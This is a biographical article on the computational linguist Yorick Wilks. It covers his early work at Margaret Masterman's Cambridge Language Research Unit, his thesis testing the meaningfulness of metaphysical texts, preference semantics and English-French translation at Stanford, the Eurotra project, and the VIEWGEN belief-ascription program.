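# Yorick Wilks (1939–2023): career and work in artificial intelligence and language

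## Cambridge and Los Angeles, to 1969: Masterman's research unit and a thesis on metaphysics

Yorick Wilks (1939–2023) was a British philosopher turned computer scientist who spent sixty years trying to make machines handle meaning in language. He is known chiefly for preference semantics, a method of interpreting a text by choosing the reading that satisfies the most expectations associated with its words, and for the research groups he built in Britain and the United States. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave him its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2008.

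### From Torquay to Pembroke College

Wilks came from a working-class household in north London, which he described to Mori (2019) in *Yorick Wilks*, an interview for the Archives of Information Technology. His father, a builder and furniture maker who had left school at thirteen or fourteen, built wooden bombers during the war and told his son firmly that he would go to Cambridge. After his father died, when Wilks was eleven, the family moved to Devon, where he attended Torquay Boys' Grammar School. The interview gives his birthplace as Buckinghamshire, but in *On Whose Shoulders?*, his speech on receiving the 2008 award, Wilks said he was born in London and came to Torquay because of the wartime evacuation of children.

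He went to Pembroke College, Cambridge, on a scholarship. According to the interview, he arrived to read physics, changed immediately to mathematics, and changed again to philosophy after a year or two; the speech doesn't mention physics. He said he gave up mathematics because being very good at it in a provincial grammar school did not make him very good at it in Cambridge. He liked to joke that his career had run steadily downhill towards easier subjects, with artificial intelligence at the bottom. He also spent much of his time on acting and left-wing politics. In the biographical chapter that opens *Words and Intelligence II* (Ahmad, Brewster and Stevenson, 2007), a friend from the Cambridge Labour Party remembers him staying away from a party pantomime until the dress rehearsal and then dominating it as the Emperor of China.

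The college's philosophy tutor was Margaret Masterman. Wilks thought her a terrible teacher and said she knew nothing about Kant, the set author in his final year. She nonetheless became the main intellectual influence on his life because of her work outside the university.

### The Cambridge Language Research Unit

Masterman ran a small private laboratory, the Cambridge Language Research Unit, in a suburb of the city. It occupied a former museum of Buddhist art that still had some of the sculptures built into its walls. Grants funded it from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s. The *Obituary* of Wilks (Tait, Gaizauskas and Bontcheva, 2023) describes the money as mainly military and intelligence funding, some of it American. When Wilks graduated in 1962, he took a job at the unit and registered for a doctorate at the university.

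The unit worked mainly on machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one human language to another. One of Wilks's example sentences, "I must take these letters to the post", shows the difficulty. French has *la poste* for the mail, *le poste* for a job and *le poteau* for a stake in the ground, so a program has to determine what "post" means before it can translate the word. Deciding which of a word's meanings fits a given text is called word-sense disambiguation.

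Masterman's group wanted to translate through an interlingua, an intermediate code for meaning. One program would turn an English sentence into the code, and another would turn the code into French, or equally well into German. To build this code, they used semantic primitives, a small set of basic elements of meaning, such as MAN, THING and MOVE, that combine to form the meanings of words. *Semantic primitives* (Spärck Jones, 2007) gives an example from Wilks's 1965 work, in which "ill" became ((NOT TRUE : LIFE) : (MAN : KIND)), very roughly the kind of person whose life is not as it should be.

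Karen Spärck Jones, a colleague of Wilks's at the unit, describes how it arrived at codes of this sort. The unit began with Roget's *Thesaurus*, which groups words under headings and lists a word with several senses under several of them. If "post" and "letters" appear in the same text, and both are listed under a heading to do with mail, the shared heading points to the right sense of "post". The headings could also serve as the interlingua. One of Masterman's assistants cut Roget's 1,000 headings to 800 and had them punched on cards. But a heading covers many words, so a program given only the heading cannot determine which French word to produce. Spärck Jones calls the scheme engagingly simple and manifestly inadequate. The unit moved on to NUDE (for "naked ideas"), a code that R. H. Richens had first devised for plant biology. It used brackets to join about 100 primitives into formulas.

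Masterman had been a pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose ideas shaped her view of these codes. Wittgenstein had described words in metaphysics as being "on holiday", away from their normal use. Wilks (1990) explains in *Themes in the work of Margaret Masterman* that she agreed the use was abnormal but thought it an ordinary part of how words work. Words could take on new senses without limit, mostly through metaphor, and metaphysics was one result. She therefore refused to treat primitives as the names of concepts in the mind or brain, as some later theorists did. She saw NUDE as a small language like any other, whose words could be ambiguous and extend their meanings. This meant she did not have to prove that the list of primitives was the right one, but, as Wilks pointed out, it is not obvious what anyone gains by reducing a natural language to a smaller one of the same kind. There was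 modest evidence in NUDE's favour, as its primitives corresponded closely to the hundred most common defining words in English dictionaries.

Unlike Wittgenstein, Masterman believed that philosophical problems had solutions. She thought experiments with computers would show how language worked, and so how metaphysics worked. She and her husband, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, had founded the Epiphany Philosophers with various scientists. The group discussed science and religion, sometimes on the radio. By Wilks's account, half the unit belonged to it. Spärck Jones and her husband Roger Needham did not, and he thought this was one reason they left for the university's computer laboratory. Wilks joined the group and remained a member until his death, and he returned to its interests in his late work on artificial intelligence and religion.

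The unit at first had no computer in the usual sense, only a Hollerith card sorter, which Wilks compared to a metal horse on four legs. It read the holes in each punched card and dropped the card into one of about ten slots, depending on how the operator had plugged in the wires at the back. Fred Parker-Rhodes, another member of the unit, had worked out that repeated sorting could in principle carry out any computation. He also believed that a grammar of the type proposed by the linguist Michael Halliday could take the form of a lattice, a mathematical ordering of classes. Wilks's first job was to combine the two ideas and use the sorter to parse sentences, working out their grammatical structure from the slots into which the cards fell. He succeeded with some sentences, and later called the result a triumph of ingenuity over practicality.

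### An Air Force contract in Santa Monica

His own research soon needed more computing power than the unit had. In a 1964 memorandum he proposed to search texts for templates, three-part patterns of primitives (agent, action, object) that give the gist of a piece of text. He calculated that an exhaustive search of a string of only twelve primitives would need 871 comparisons. The unit eventually acquired a small computer, an ICL 1202 designed for sums in pounds, shillings and pence, which held about 1,200 numbers on a revolving drum. Cambridge had a large machine, the Atlas, but a student in Wilks's position had no right to use it.

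Rowena Swanson, who directed research funding for the US Air Force, one of the unit's sponsors, heard that Wilks needed a computer and offered him a contract of his own. On paper, the contract went through an Institute for Formal Studies in Los Angeles, which Wilks described as a telephone answering service plus the headed notepaper of E. Mark Gold, the mathematician who later founded learnability theory. Wilks did the computing at System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, where he was loosely attached to the language group. He dated the move to 1966, though Tait and colleagues put it in 1965. He recalled using an IBM 360, but Wilks (1968), in *On-Line Semantic Analysis of English Texts*, names the Q32, a time-shared computer that he operated from a teletype.

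When the Air Force money ran out, he stayed in Los Angeles for about two years, by his own estimate, and supported himself by playing small comic parts on television while he finished the thesis.

### The thesis: Carnap's test and a rival

Wilks's first supervisor was a specialist in Kant, and the two disliked each other. Braithwaite then took Wilks on as a favour to Masterman. Braithwaite held the Knightbridge chair of moral philosophy, though he was really a logician and philosopher of science. By Wilks's account, he was kind and protective but not at all interested in the thesis, which was about what, if anything, distinguishes metaphysical writing from ordinary writing.

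The thesis started from the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who had hoped to show by formal means that metaphysics was meaningless. English grammar rules out "Caesar is and" but allows "Caesar is triangular", which also seems to mean nothing. Carnap thought that a stricter set of rules, which he called logical syntax, could exclude the second sentence, and metaphysical sentences too, by the same procedure as the first. He never wrote such rules out in detail or applied them to actual texts.

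Wilks thought that a supposedly meaningless sentence usually has too many readings, rather than none, as Carnap supposed. "Decidability and Natural Language", first published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1971 and reprinted in *Words and Intelligence I*, a volume of his selected papers (Wilks 2007), is the fullest statement of this argument. There he proposed that a text is meaningful if and only if it has exactly one interpretation relative to some dictionary. "I found I hadn't got a jack" fails this test because it doesn't settle whether the speaker is playing cards or changing a wheel. If a sentence about a flat tyre is added, the two together pass, though the original sentence still fails on its own.

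This seems to make a great many ordinary sentences meaningless, as Wilks knew. He replied that when someone challenges a sentence, people tell a story around it until only one reading is left. They do this for "I hadn't got a jack" and for Noam Chomsky's example "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", perhaps with a story about untried ideas and the sleeping brain. This is good evidence that speakers rely on context to explain what they mean, but it does not establish that the sentence was meaningless before the story was told. One could as easily hold that an ambiguous sentence has two meanings. Wilks set aside poetry, allegory and jokes as special cases.

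Fixing the sense of each word is not enough either. Wilks made up a passage in which a speaker asks whether you like his car, says that he always wears a flower, and adds that the seats are leather. The sense of each word is clear, yet the passage is about nothing. The test therefore requires a single reading of the whole text, which the reader finds through overlaps of meaning between its parts.

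The *Mind* paper also criticised Chomsky. His grammars were meant to produce all and only the grammatical sentences of English, which presupposes agreement about which sentences those are. Wilks found no such agreement in the interesting cases. The logician Haskell Curry thought "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical, the linguist Roman Jakobson thought it grammatical but false, and the philosopher Paul Ziff thought it ungrammatical though not nonsensical. A speaker can defend a claim that a sentence has a meaning by explaining what it means, but Wilks saw no comparable way to defend a claim that it is grammatical. He concluded that meaningfulness was the better property to test for.

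### Spinoza on the Q32

Wilks's view of metaphysics drew on a short paper about Spinoza's *Ethics* by a philosopher named Bosanquet. Spinoza laid the book out as a series of proofs. Bosanquet held that the proofs fail as logic and that Spinoza was using rhetoric to impose a new sense of a word on the reader. Together with Wilks's test, this suggests an experiment in which a program searches for a single reading of Spinoza's text. The program should fail when it has only the ordinary senses of words and succeed once it is given the new sense.

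Wilks chose five paragraphs from philosophers and, as controls, five from editorials in *The Times*. *Interactive Semantic Analysis of English Paragraphs* (Wilks 1969) lists the philosophers as Descartes, Leibniz, Spinoza, Hume and Wittgenstein, but in 2008 Wilks remembered Kant in place of Hume.

The dictionary gave each sense of a word a formula made of primitives. "Compass", meaning an instrument that points north, was ((((THIS POINT) TO) SIGN) THING). The last primitive, called the head, gives the general category, so a compass is a kind of THING. Wilks later spoke of about 80 primitives, but the 1969 paper lists 53, any of which could be preceded by NOT.

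The program cut each paragraph into fragments about the length of a clause and looked for templates that matched the heads. Wilks explained the next steps with the sentence "The old salt is damp". One formula for "salt" has the head MAN, for an old sailor, and another has the head STUFF, for sodium chloride. KIND is the head for qualities such as dampness. Two templates therefore fit, MAN + BE + KIND and STUFF + BE + KIND, and the sentence alone doesn't show which is right. If it continues "but the cake is still dry", the cake is also STUFF, and the repetition favours the chemical. If it continues "though the bed was properly prepared", the formula for "bed" includes MAN, because beds are for people, and this favours the sailor. When two fragments overlapped strongly enough, the program merged them and tried to merge the result with others, until a single item covered the paragraph. It then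 printed the sense it had chosen for each word.

The program analysed all five newspaper paragraphs successfully but failed on two of the philosophical ones, and the teletype printed a message that all paths were blocked. A further routine, which Wilks called the sense constructer, then found the fragment that had combined least well with its neighbours, took the troublesome word from it, and searched the rest of the paragraph for the word with the closest formula. The teletype printed a proposal to give the first word the sense of the second. If the operator typed YES, the program repeated the whole analysis with the enlarged dictionary.

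According to the 2008 speech, the routine gave "God" in the Spinoza text an existing sense of "Nature", after which the passage fitted together and counted as meaningful. Wilks thought this supported Bosanquet: Spinoza's real aim, whether he knew it or not, was to persuade his readers that "God" could mean "Nature". The less dramatic specimen run that Wilks published in 1968 uses the wording of a proposition in the *Ethics* about whether two substances can share a nature or attribute. On the teletype, the program proposed reading "attribute" as "nature". Even with that change accepted, it could not decide between two senses of "two" in the first fragment.

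Wilks called the program a toy. In 2008 he put its vocabulary at about 500 words, though in an earlier paper, quoted by Ahmad and colleagues, he gave about 800. Either figure was large for the period and for long afterwards. He liked to cite a later survey that found working language programs had an average vocabulary of 36 words. The program was somewhat persuasive as a demonstration, because no one had ever run Carnap's test on anything, while a machine could apply Wilks's rival test to real prose. His test also included a procedure for learning from a failure as well as reporting it.

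The program's results revealed little about Spinoza. Wilks had written the dictionary from a word list of the same ten paragraphs. He had also worked out the structure of some of the newspaper texts by hand to decide which primitives should count as close to one another, so the program's success with those texts was not a test on new material. He had written the formulas for "God" and "Nature" himself, and a routine that searches for similar formulas will pair two words that the dictionary maker has coded alike, whatever Spinoza meant. An operator who knew what the thesis was meant to prove then had to approve the match.

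Wilks stated some of the limits himself. In 1968 he wrote that a text is not meaningless just because one program with one dictionary fails to resolve it, since no dictionary can list every possible use of a word. He suggested that meaningfulness might be a matter of degree, depending on how many new senses a text needed before it could be resolved. This was much less strict than the all-or-nothing rule in *Mind*. Spärck Jones drew the practical lesson from Wilks's early experiments that even tiny texts needed a great deal of apparatus.

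Wilks gave 1967 in one account and 1968 in another as the year he submitted the thesis. Tait and colleagues date the doctorate to 1968. The thesis had a long appendix of program code, which the philosophy faculty had never seen before, and a yellow binding, although the regulations required black or brown. Apart from the *Mind* paper, Wilks published the philosophical side only in an obscure journal at McGill University. The computational side became his first book, *Grammar, Meaning and the Machine Analysis of Language*, in 1972. By then he had returned to Cambridge and, in 1969, left for Stanford.

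### Masterman's literary executor

Masterman died in 1986, and Wilks discovered that she had made him her literary executor. She had never written a book and wanted him to make one from her papers. Getting the permissions took twenty years. *Language, Cohesion and Form* came out in 2005, with commentaries in which Wilks argued that Masterman had come close to a computational theory of meaning based on Wittgenstein's ideas.

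Wilks had been more guarded in a 1988 lecture on Masterman's work. He credited her with several ideas that others later rediscovered, including using whole dictionaries and thesauri as data and analysing sentences by meaning before grammar. He was unpersuaded by the project that filled much of her last twenty years, an attempt to divide written text into the units a speaker would say in one breath and to parse it from those units. He also allowed that some would find the idea of a Wittgensteinian linguistics self-contradictory, since any fixed formalism must fall short of a language that people can always extend.

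## Stanford to Essex, 1969–1985: preference semantics and machine translation

Wilks arrived at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1969, by sheer chance, he told Mori. John McCarthy ran the laboratory on American defence money and let people work on almost anything they liked. McCarthy had invented Lisp, the programming language that artificial intelligence researchers used for decades, and thought machines should reason in formal logic.

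Several people on Wilks's corridor took other approaches to language. Terry Winograd had just come from MIT, where he had written a program that discussed toy blocks on a simulated table. Roger Schank was developing Conceptual Dependency, another scheme for representing meaning with primitives, and Kenneth Colby's team was building PARRY, a program that conversed like a paranoid patient. Wilks recalled that he and Schank agreed on far more than they disagreed on, but neither would give up his notation. He also thought Schank was right that diagrams persuade people better than talk of processes does. In the biography published by Ahmad and colleagues, Schank remembers McCarthy saying he wished Schank, Winograd and Wilks were not there.

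### Translation as a test of meaning

At Stanford, Wilks dropped the metaphysics from his thesis and turned its method of analysing meaning into a program that translated English into French. Machine translation had been out of favour since what Wilks (1977) called its collapse in 1966. Marvin Minsky had argued that no program could translate a text without understanding it. In *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English*, Wilks (1975) agreed and concluded that translation was a good way to test whether a program had understood a text. Anyone who knew French could judge the output without learning the formalism behind it. Having a program obey commands about physical objects could not test whether it understood texts about friendship or the United Nations.

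*Machine Translation* (1970), a note in McCarthy's computer directory, proposed that the laboratory begin with a restricted formal language, free of grammatical ambiguity, and translate from that into English and French, whereas Wilks's program started from ordinary English. The note also recorded that people in the project held two views of semantic content, and that exploring both would probably require two translators.

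By 1975 the program had a vocabulary of about 600 words and could take a short paragraph as input. In a published sample, someone drinks wine out of a glass, drinks out of despair and throws the glasses out of the window. The program produced *dans un verre*, *par désespoir* and *par la fenêtre*, using more than one French preposition for "out of".

### Formulas and primitives

Wilks called his method preference semantics. It kept the word formulas of the thesis program, which now also recorded what each word normally goes with. This is the 1975 formula for the verb "drink":

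`((*ANI SUBJ) (((FLOW STUFF) OBJE) ((SELF IN) (((*ANI (THRU PART)) TO) (BE CAUSE)))))`

The head, CAUSE, makes drinking a kind of causing. SUBJ marks the agent and \*ANI covers people, animals and human groups, so the normal drinker is animate. OBJE marks the object, and FLOW STUFF means a liquid. The rest describes the liquid entering the drinker through an opening in the body. Wilks thought it would be "simply irresponsible" to add MOUTH as a primitive whenever a definition became awkward.

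Wilks called the expectations about agent and object "preferences" because a sentence could violate them and still make sense. Linguists such as Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor had proposed similar conditions, called selection restrictions, but these ruled out any reading that violated them.

Wilks, like Masterman, largely accepted the obvious objection that MAN, CAUSE and STUFF are just English words in capital letters. Spärck Jones reports that he borrowed an analogy from the linguist Geoffrey Sampson, who compared primitives to pound notes. A note carries a promise to pay, and its holder can exchange it for other things, but never for gold. Similarly, one can explain a primitive in other words but never exchange it for a pure concept. Wilks pointed out that dictionaries also define words using other words. This answers the charge of circularity, but it means that the only reason to choose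 one list of primitives over another is that it works better for a task such as translation. Wilks himself said that the particular codings in his formulas did not matter, as long as the formulas contained about that much information.

### Templates and the case against grammar

The program cut a text into fragments at punctuation marks, conjunctions and prepositions. It then looked for templates much as the thesis program had, by checking the heads of the formulas against a list of permitted triples. In "Small men sometimes father big sons", the noun sense of "father" has the head MAN and gives no usable triple. The verb sense has the head CAUSE, because to father someone is to cause them to have life, and MAN CAUSE MAN is on the list. The program therefore took "father" as a verb.

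Often several templates fit. In "The big policeman interrogated the crook", "crook" could mean a criminal or a shepherd's staff, since the templates MAN FORCE MAN and MAN FORCE THING are both permitted. The program then counts satisfied preferences. "Big" prefers to describe a physical object, which a policeman is, and "interrogate" prefers a human agent and a human object. The criminal reading satisfies all three preferences and the staff reading only two. The program chooses the criminal because that reading has the most connections between its parts, or in Wilks's phrase the greatest semantic density.

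Wilks's program used no separate grammar, which put him at odds with the followers of Noam Chomsky. They held that a theory of language should begin with syntax, the rules of sentence structure, and describe it independently of meaning. Wilks replied that such grammars sort sentences into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a listener tries to interpret whatever was said and changes the rules if necessary. He also tried to show that preferences could replace syntactic rules. For "John gave Mary the book", the program finds one template in which John gives a book and another in which he gives Mary. It chooses the first because "Mary" can then attach to "gave" as the recipient and "the" can attach to "book", while the second template allows neither link.

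Wilks claimed that this method could produce virtually all the results of a conventional grammar for the same sentences. The example doesn't fully support this claim, because it needs a rule allowing a noun immediately to the right of "give" to be the recipient, which is a fact about English word order in any notation. Spärck Jones thought there was more to syntax than Wilks allowed. When Branimir Boguraev developed the method at Cambridge in the late 1970s, he kept the formulas and preferences but restored a conventional grammatical parser. His program resolved ambiguities successfully, as he showed by having it paraphrase its input. This suggests that the preferences were useful independently of Wilks's case against grammar.

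### Linking the fragments

Wilks joined the templates of different fragments with larger patterns that he called paraplates. He attached a list of them to each preposition, with the strictest first. In "I put the key in the lock", "lock" may mean a fastener or part of a canal. One paraplate for "in" requires only that something moves into a container, which is true of both kinds of lock. A stricter one also requires the two objects to share a purpose. The formulas for "key" and for the fastener both include closing something, so this paraplate fits and determines the meanings of "in" and "lock" together.

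The program could also use preferences to identify what a pronoun refers to. One of Wilks's examples was "I bought the wine, sat on a rock and drank it". The program tries both the wine and the rock as the meaning of "it". The formula for "drink" prefers an animate subject and a liquid object. The speaker is animate in both readings, but only wine is a liquid, so the program chooses the wine because that reading satisfies both preferences.

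Interpreting some pronouns requires knowledge of the world. In "The soldiers fired at the women and we saw several of them fall", "them" could mean either group, and a French translation must choose because the pronouns differ. The formula for "fire at" includes the aim of striking an animate target, so the program infers that the soldiers strike the women. It then applies a rule that animate things tend to fall when struck, and concludes that "them" means the women. Another chain of inferences might lead to the soldiers, but it would be longer, and the program prefers the shortest chain.

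McCarthy saw schemes like Wilks's and Schank's as at best an intermediate step between language and a full representation in logic. He also thought that numerical measures had no place in artificial intelligence, except perhaps in the early stages of computer vision. Wilks replied that his rules were not statements that had to be true. A program could keep the rule about falling alongside a report of someone who was struck and did not even stagger, while in a deductive system the two would contradict each other. The program also ought to reconsider its choice if the next sentence said that after ten minutes hardly a soldier was left standing.

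The two men were closer in practice than this exchange suggests. In *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Machine Translation*, Wilks (1972) hoped to connect his representation to predicate calculus, a standard form of logic, so that the program could answer very simple questions. In *An Intelligent Analyser and Generator for Natural Language*, Wilks and Herskovits (1977) still left room for a deductive system. They also noted that the program had very few inference rules, so the example of the soldiers does not show whether the shortest chain would remain a good guide among thousands of rules. In 2008 Wilks suggested that the halfway house might be the right place to stop, because full logical representations had never worked on a large scale.

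Wilks was less sure of another principle behind the method, that the right reading is the one carrying the least information. "He was named after his father" normally means that the two share a name. It could also mean that the son received his name later than his father did, which is always true and so carries no information. Wilks amended the principle to exclude such readings, and admitted he was not sure that he and his colleagues had ever proved any of this.

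### Generating the French

Annette Herskovits worked with Wilks on the French side of the program. Each English word sense had one or more patterns, called stereotypes, for expressing it in French. "Advise" had two stereotypes, *conseiller à* for a human object, as in *conseiller à mes enfants*, and *conseiller* with a direct object for anything else, as in *je conseille la patience*. A stereotype could also control a later part of the sentence, so that "urge" produced *exhorter à* even though similar verbs took *de*.

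These patterns stayed attached to the formulas throughout the analysis. Wilks acknowledged that the intermediate code was therefore not wholly independent of French, though he considered it very largely so. Spärck Jones was puzzled about how such general formulas could preserve details like the choice between "the" and "a", and supposed that the system must also have used an ordinary bilingual dictionary.

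### When a car drinks gasoline

"My car drinks gasoline" violates the preference of "drink" for an animate agent. Wilks's program still accepts the sentence, whereas a program that treated the preference as a strict rule would reject it. His program keeps every reading and chooses the one that satisfies the most preferences. The reading in which the car drinks satisfies only one of the verb's two preferences, so it would lose to any that satisfied both, but there is no other reading. Wilks could therefore treat metaphor as a normal use of language.

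In 1983 Fass and Wilks, in *Preference Semantics, Ill-Formedness, and Metaphor*, took up a harder case from the linguist Frank Van Eynde, "That chopper drinks gasoline". A chopper can be a helicopter or an axe. The formulas for both have the head THING, so they get the same score:

| Sentence | Reading | Animate agent | Liquid object | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I bought the wine, sat on a rock and drank it | "it" is the wine | yes | yes | 2 |
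| I bought the wine, sat on a rock and drank it | "it" is the rock | yes | no | 1 |
| My car drinks gasoline | only reading | no | yes | 1 |
| That chopper drinks gasoline | helicopter | no | yes | 1 |
| That chopper drinks gasoline | axe | no | yes | 1 |

Counting satisfied preferences can't distinguish a sensible metaphor from nonsense when both break the same preference. Van Eynde proposed adding a primitive VEHICLE and a rule that treats vehicles as animate when they are the agents of certain verbs. The helicopter reading then has the highest score, two, and is chosen.

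The program could accept a sentence about a car drinking gasoline without working out what drinking means for a car. In a 1978 paper, Wilks tried to supply that meaning with pseudo-texts, which were sets of facts about the world written in the same code as the texts. The pseudo-text for "car" would include the fact that cars consume gasoline, and the program would replace the formula for "drink" with the one for "consume".

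Fass and Wilks looked for something less cumbersome. The program could treat the car as animate or change "drink" to accept vehicles. Making the car animate helps if the sentence continues "and purred to itself", because purring also requires an animate agent. But if it continues "and does not work well", an animate car leads the program to choose *travailler*, the French verb for people working, instead of *marcher*, the verb for machines. Changing "drink" avoids this mistake and also works for "The car drank gasoline and the taxi diesel". Fass and Wilks therefore proposed keeping both versions until the next clause showed which was right. They did not regard their examples as decisive, and expected each strategy to fail on other sentences.

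### Six hundred words

Spärck Jones had the most serious doubts about whether any of this would work beyond a small vocabulary. She acknowledged that 600 entries was considerable for the time, and that the program had translated a range of paragraphs. But Wilks's papers reused a limited set of examples, and each new difficulty seemed to require another layer of apparatus, making the result what she called "increasingly baroque". Wilks admitted that he had not programmed the pseudo-texts, and she found no evidence for the strategy.

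Wilks conceded in the 1970s that his testing had been modest, but maintained that the lists of templates, paraplates and inference rules would stay small. A program with 600 words could not test that prediction. The dictionary was a problem in any case, because someone had to write a formula for every sense of every word. Boguraev met the same difficulty, as did Spärck Jones and John Tait, who radically simplified the formulas for a project on searching texts. Wilks eventually turned to extracting the information automatically from published dictionaries, which Spärck Jones thought was the correct strategy.

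### Lugano, Edinburgh and Essex

In 1974 Wilks moved to the Institute for Semantic and Cognitive Studies in Lugano, Switzerland, where he took Schank's former position. The institute's patron, an Italian named Dalle Molle, had made his money from the liqueur Cynar and wanted a universal language of reasoning. By Wilks's account, the director satisfied him by claiming to be inventing one while the staff worked on artificial intelligence. Wilks began studying how people represent one another's beliefs while at the institute.

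In March 1975 the group of eight ran a week-long tutorial on artificial intelligence and language. About 100 people came, most of them postgraduates. Margaret King, who had come from Manchester as Wilks's programmer, remembered it as the first of its kind in Europe and thought it helped to create a research community there. The lecturers turned their notes into a book, *Computational Semantics* (1976), which Wilks edited with Eugene Charniak. King recalled that the lecturers met every week or two to harshly criticize one another's manuscripts.

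When the institute moved to Geneva, Wilks did not go with it, which he blamed on a prejudice against the city of Calvin. He spent 1975–76 as a visiting fellow in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, where he continued the work on belief, gave public lectures and argued in the department's coffee room for meaning over syntax. He also sang in *The Mikado*. After one performance he told Patrick Hanks, a lexicographer bewildered by academic semantics, that Hanks had been reading the wrong kind. Hanks later gave up his job to study with Wilks.

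Wilks was in his late thirties and had never held a regular university post when he became a reader in linguistics at the University of Essex in 1976. He had read an introduction to the subject on the train to the interview. He said he became a professor in 1977, though Ahmad and colleagues say it was two years after his arrival. He headed the department from 1980 to 1983.

His colleague Doug Arnold remembered that the rather insular department became much more outgoing under Wilks, with new grants and international visitors. Money for artificial intelligence was scarce in Britain after the critical Lighthill Report, and several of the university's researchers left the country. Pat Hayes, one of them, thought Wilks's decision to stay kept Essex known in the field. When the government put new money into computing through the Alvey Programme, Wilks organised a bid by several departments that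 led to a cognitive science centre and several new jobs.

Wilks found that a linguistics department was a poor base for seeking artificial intelligence grants, and in 1984 he moved to a chair in computer science. According to Derek Partridge, a colleague, the university expected him to teach the introductory course, but he declined, saying he knew nothing about the subject.

### Eurotra

While at Essex, Wilks helped found Eurotra, the European Community's attempt to build its own machine translation system. The European Commission had more documents than its translators could handle and was using SYSTRAN, a program originally developed to let American scientists read Russian research. Wilks thought SYSTRAN was not bad, but said the Commission disliked it largely because it was American. Discussions about a replacement began in about 1977. The project ran from 1982 to 1993 and aimed to produce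 a prototype for Danish, Dutch, English, French, German and Italian, with Greek, Portuguese and Spanish added later.

Wilks recalled that the British controlled the software and the French controlled the theory, which came mainly from Bernard Vauquois of Grenoble. The design divided translation into independent stages. Wilks approved of this but thought the theory was wrong. The British argued against the theory without success. He also blamed poor management by Serge Perschke, the Commission official in charge, whom he otherwise liked. Margaret King, by then director of the Geneva institute, chaired the scientific committee.

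In 2019 Wilks told Mori that Eurotra had spent 70 million euros to translate about 26 sentences. He was speaking from memory 26 years after the project ended. He had opposed its design and had left Essex eight years before it ended. His figures are therefore more useful as a sign of his exasperation than as a record of the project's spending. But his general verdict matches that of Ahmad and colleagues, who describe wide agreement that the project failed technically.

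Wilks also said that Eurotra had trained many people in computational linguistics and created a European community of researchers who could talk to one another. Ahmad and colleagues agree, and add that it made machine translation respectable again. Arnold said that Eurotra's money established Essex as a centre for the subject. Wilks did not claim that the British would necessarily have built a better system. But he could see that the project was going to fail, and admitted that he left for New Mexico in 1985 partly because he did not want to be there when it did.

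## New Mexico and Sheffield, 1985–2002: two laboratories and the turn to statistical methods

Wilks left Essex to direct a new artificial intelligence laboratory in Las Cruces, in southern New Mexico. In 1985 the state funded six centres of excellence and placed the one for computer science at New Mexico State University. Wilks told Mori that the founding money was five million dollars. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the state funded the centre for four years, after which it had to support itself.

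### The Computing Research Laboratory

The Computing Research Laboratory began with robotics and computer vision. Wilks added a large programme on language, involving linguists and psychologists, and won enough contracts to replace its state funding. His colleague Louise Guthrie remembered a staff of about 65 and a self-supporting budget of about $4 million a year. The University of Sheffield's *In Memoriam* notice for Wilks gives the number of researchers as more than 50.

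Ted Dunning, who worked on statistical methods there, recalled that Wilks hired good people and let them contradict him. At first Wilks did not think statistics was the right way to study language, but he allowed Dunning to pursue it, and it became a major area of the laboratory's research. Dunning also remembered the Cadillac, pink inside and out, that Wilks bought for $800 and was sorry to leave behind.

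Much of the language work addressed the problem that had held back preference semantics, the labour of writing formulas by hand. Published dictionaries already described word senses, but for human readers. The words in a definition are themselves ambiguous, and a program can't tell which senses the lexicographer meant. In the preface to Wilks's selected papers, his editors describe several remedies the laboratory tried. One counted how often words occurred together in definitions. Another aimed to convert a whole dictionary into a "machine tractable" one, in which every defining word was marked with a single sense, and to identify a core set of basic terms from which the other definitions could be built. A third generated formulas for preference semantics automatically.

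Brian Slator's program PREMO used this material. Wilks and Hartley explain in *Belief Ascription and Model Generative Reasoning* that PREMO kept all the partial readings of a sentence in a queue. It advanced the reading with the highest score by one word, scored it again and returned it to the queue. PREMO chose the first reading to reach the end of the sentence. The scores included subject codes from the *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*, which helped with a well-known counterexample to the older method: "He licked the gun all over and the stock tasted good". Because "tasted" suggests food, a program that looked only at the last clause might well take "stock" to mean soup. The subject codes let PREMO take account of the earlier mention of a gun. Wilks and Hartley planned to use PREMO on hastily written military reports full of grammatical errors.

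### VIEWGEN: working out what someone else believes

Wilks had been interested in belief since his time in Lugano and Edinburgh. In *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments* (1983), Wilks and Bien proposed that a program could compute what A believes about B from information it already had about each of them. In New Mexico, Wilks developed the idea with Afzal Ballim and John Barnden in a program called VIEWGEN.

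They thought that understanding even simple sentences required belief ascription, working out what another person believes. In "He told his mother about the murder in the park", the park may be where the murder happened or where he told her. A listener's choice depends on whether she thinks the speaker believes there was a murder in a park and expects her to believe it too.

Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, illustrate the method with a program acting as a medical diagnostician. The program believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, and it has recorded that John thinks he is healthy. To work out John's view of himself, it opens a space for John's beliefs inside its own and tries to move its beliefs about John into that space. Nothing there contradicts the belief about his height, so the program assumes that John shares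 it. John's belief that he is healthy blocks the program's belief that he is not. The program therefore represents John as believing that he is six feet tall and healthy.

The program can repeat this step to work out what John thinks his wife believes about him. It opens a space for her inside John's space and copies John's beliefs into it. By default, John is then taken to think that she also believes he is healthy, because the program's own belief about his health was kept out of John's space. If John had heard his wife telling him to see a doctor, that evidence would keep his belief that he is healthy out of her space.

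The program therefore stored only those of other people's beliefs that differed from its own, and worked out the rest when it needed them. Earlier work by Raymond Perrault and others in Toronto had assumed that the nested sets of beliefs were in place before the reasoning started. Ballim and colleagues asked readers whether they already knew what Mr Gorbachev believed the US president believed about Colonel Qaddafi. People can work out an answer, but they probably don't have one ready.

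The default goes wrong with specialist knowledge. Suppose the diagnostician also believes that a certain blood result indicates anaemia. John has never said anything to the contrary, so the program ascribes the belief to him and talks to him as if he could read his own blood test. Wilks and his colleagues treated such beliefs as atypical, along with secrets and knowledge of oneself, such as how many fillings one has. The program should ascribe them only when it has a reason, for instance that the other person is one's dentist. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, a later paper on VIEWGEN, describes a second rule for these cases, which uses stereotypes to ascribe expert medical knowledge to doctors. This corrects the mistake about John, but only if someone has already specified which beliefs are specialist and who is likely to hold them.

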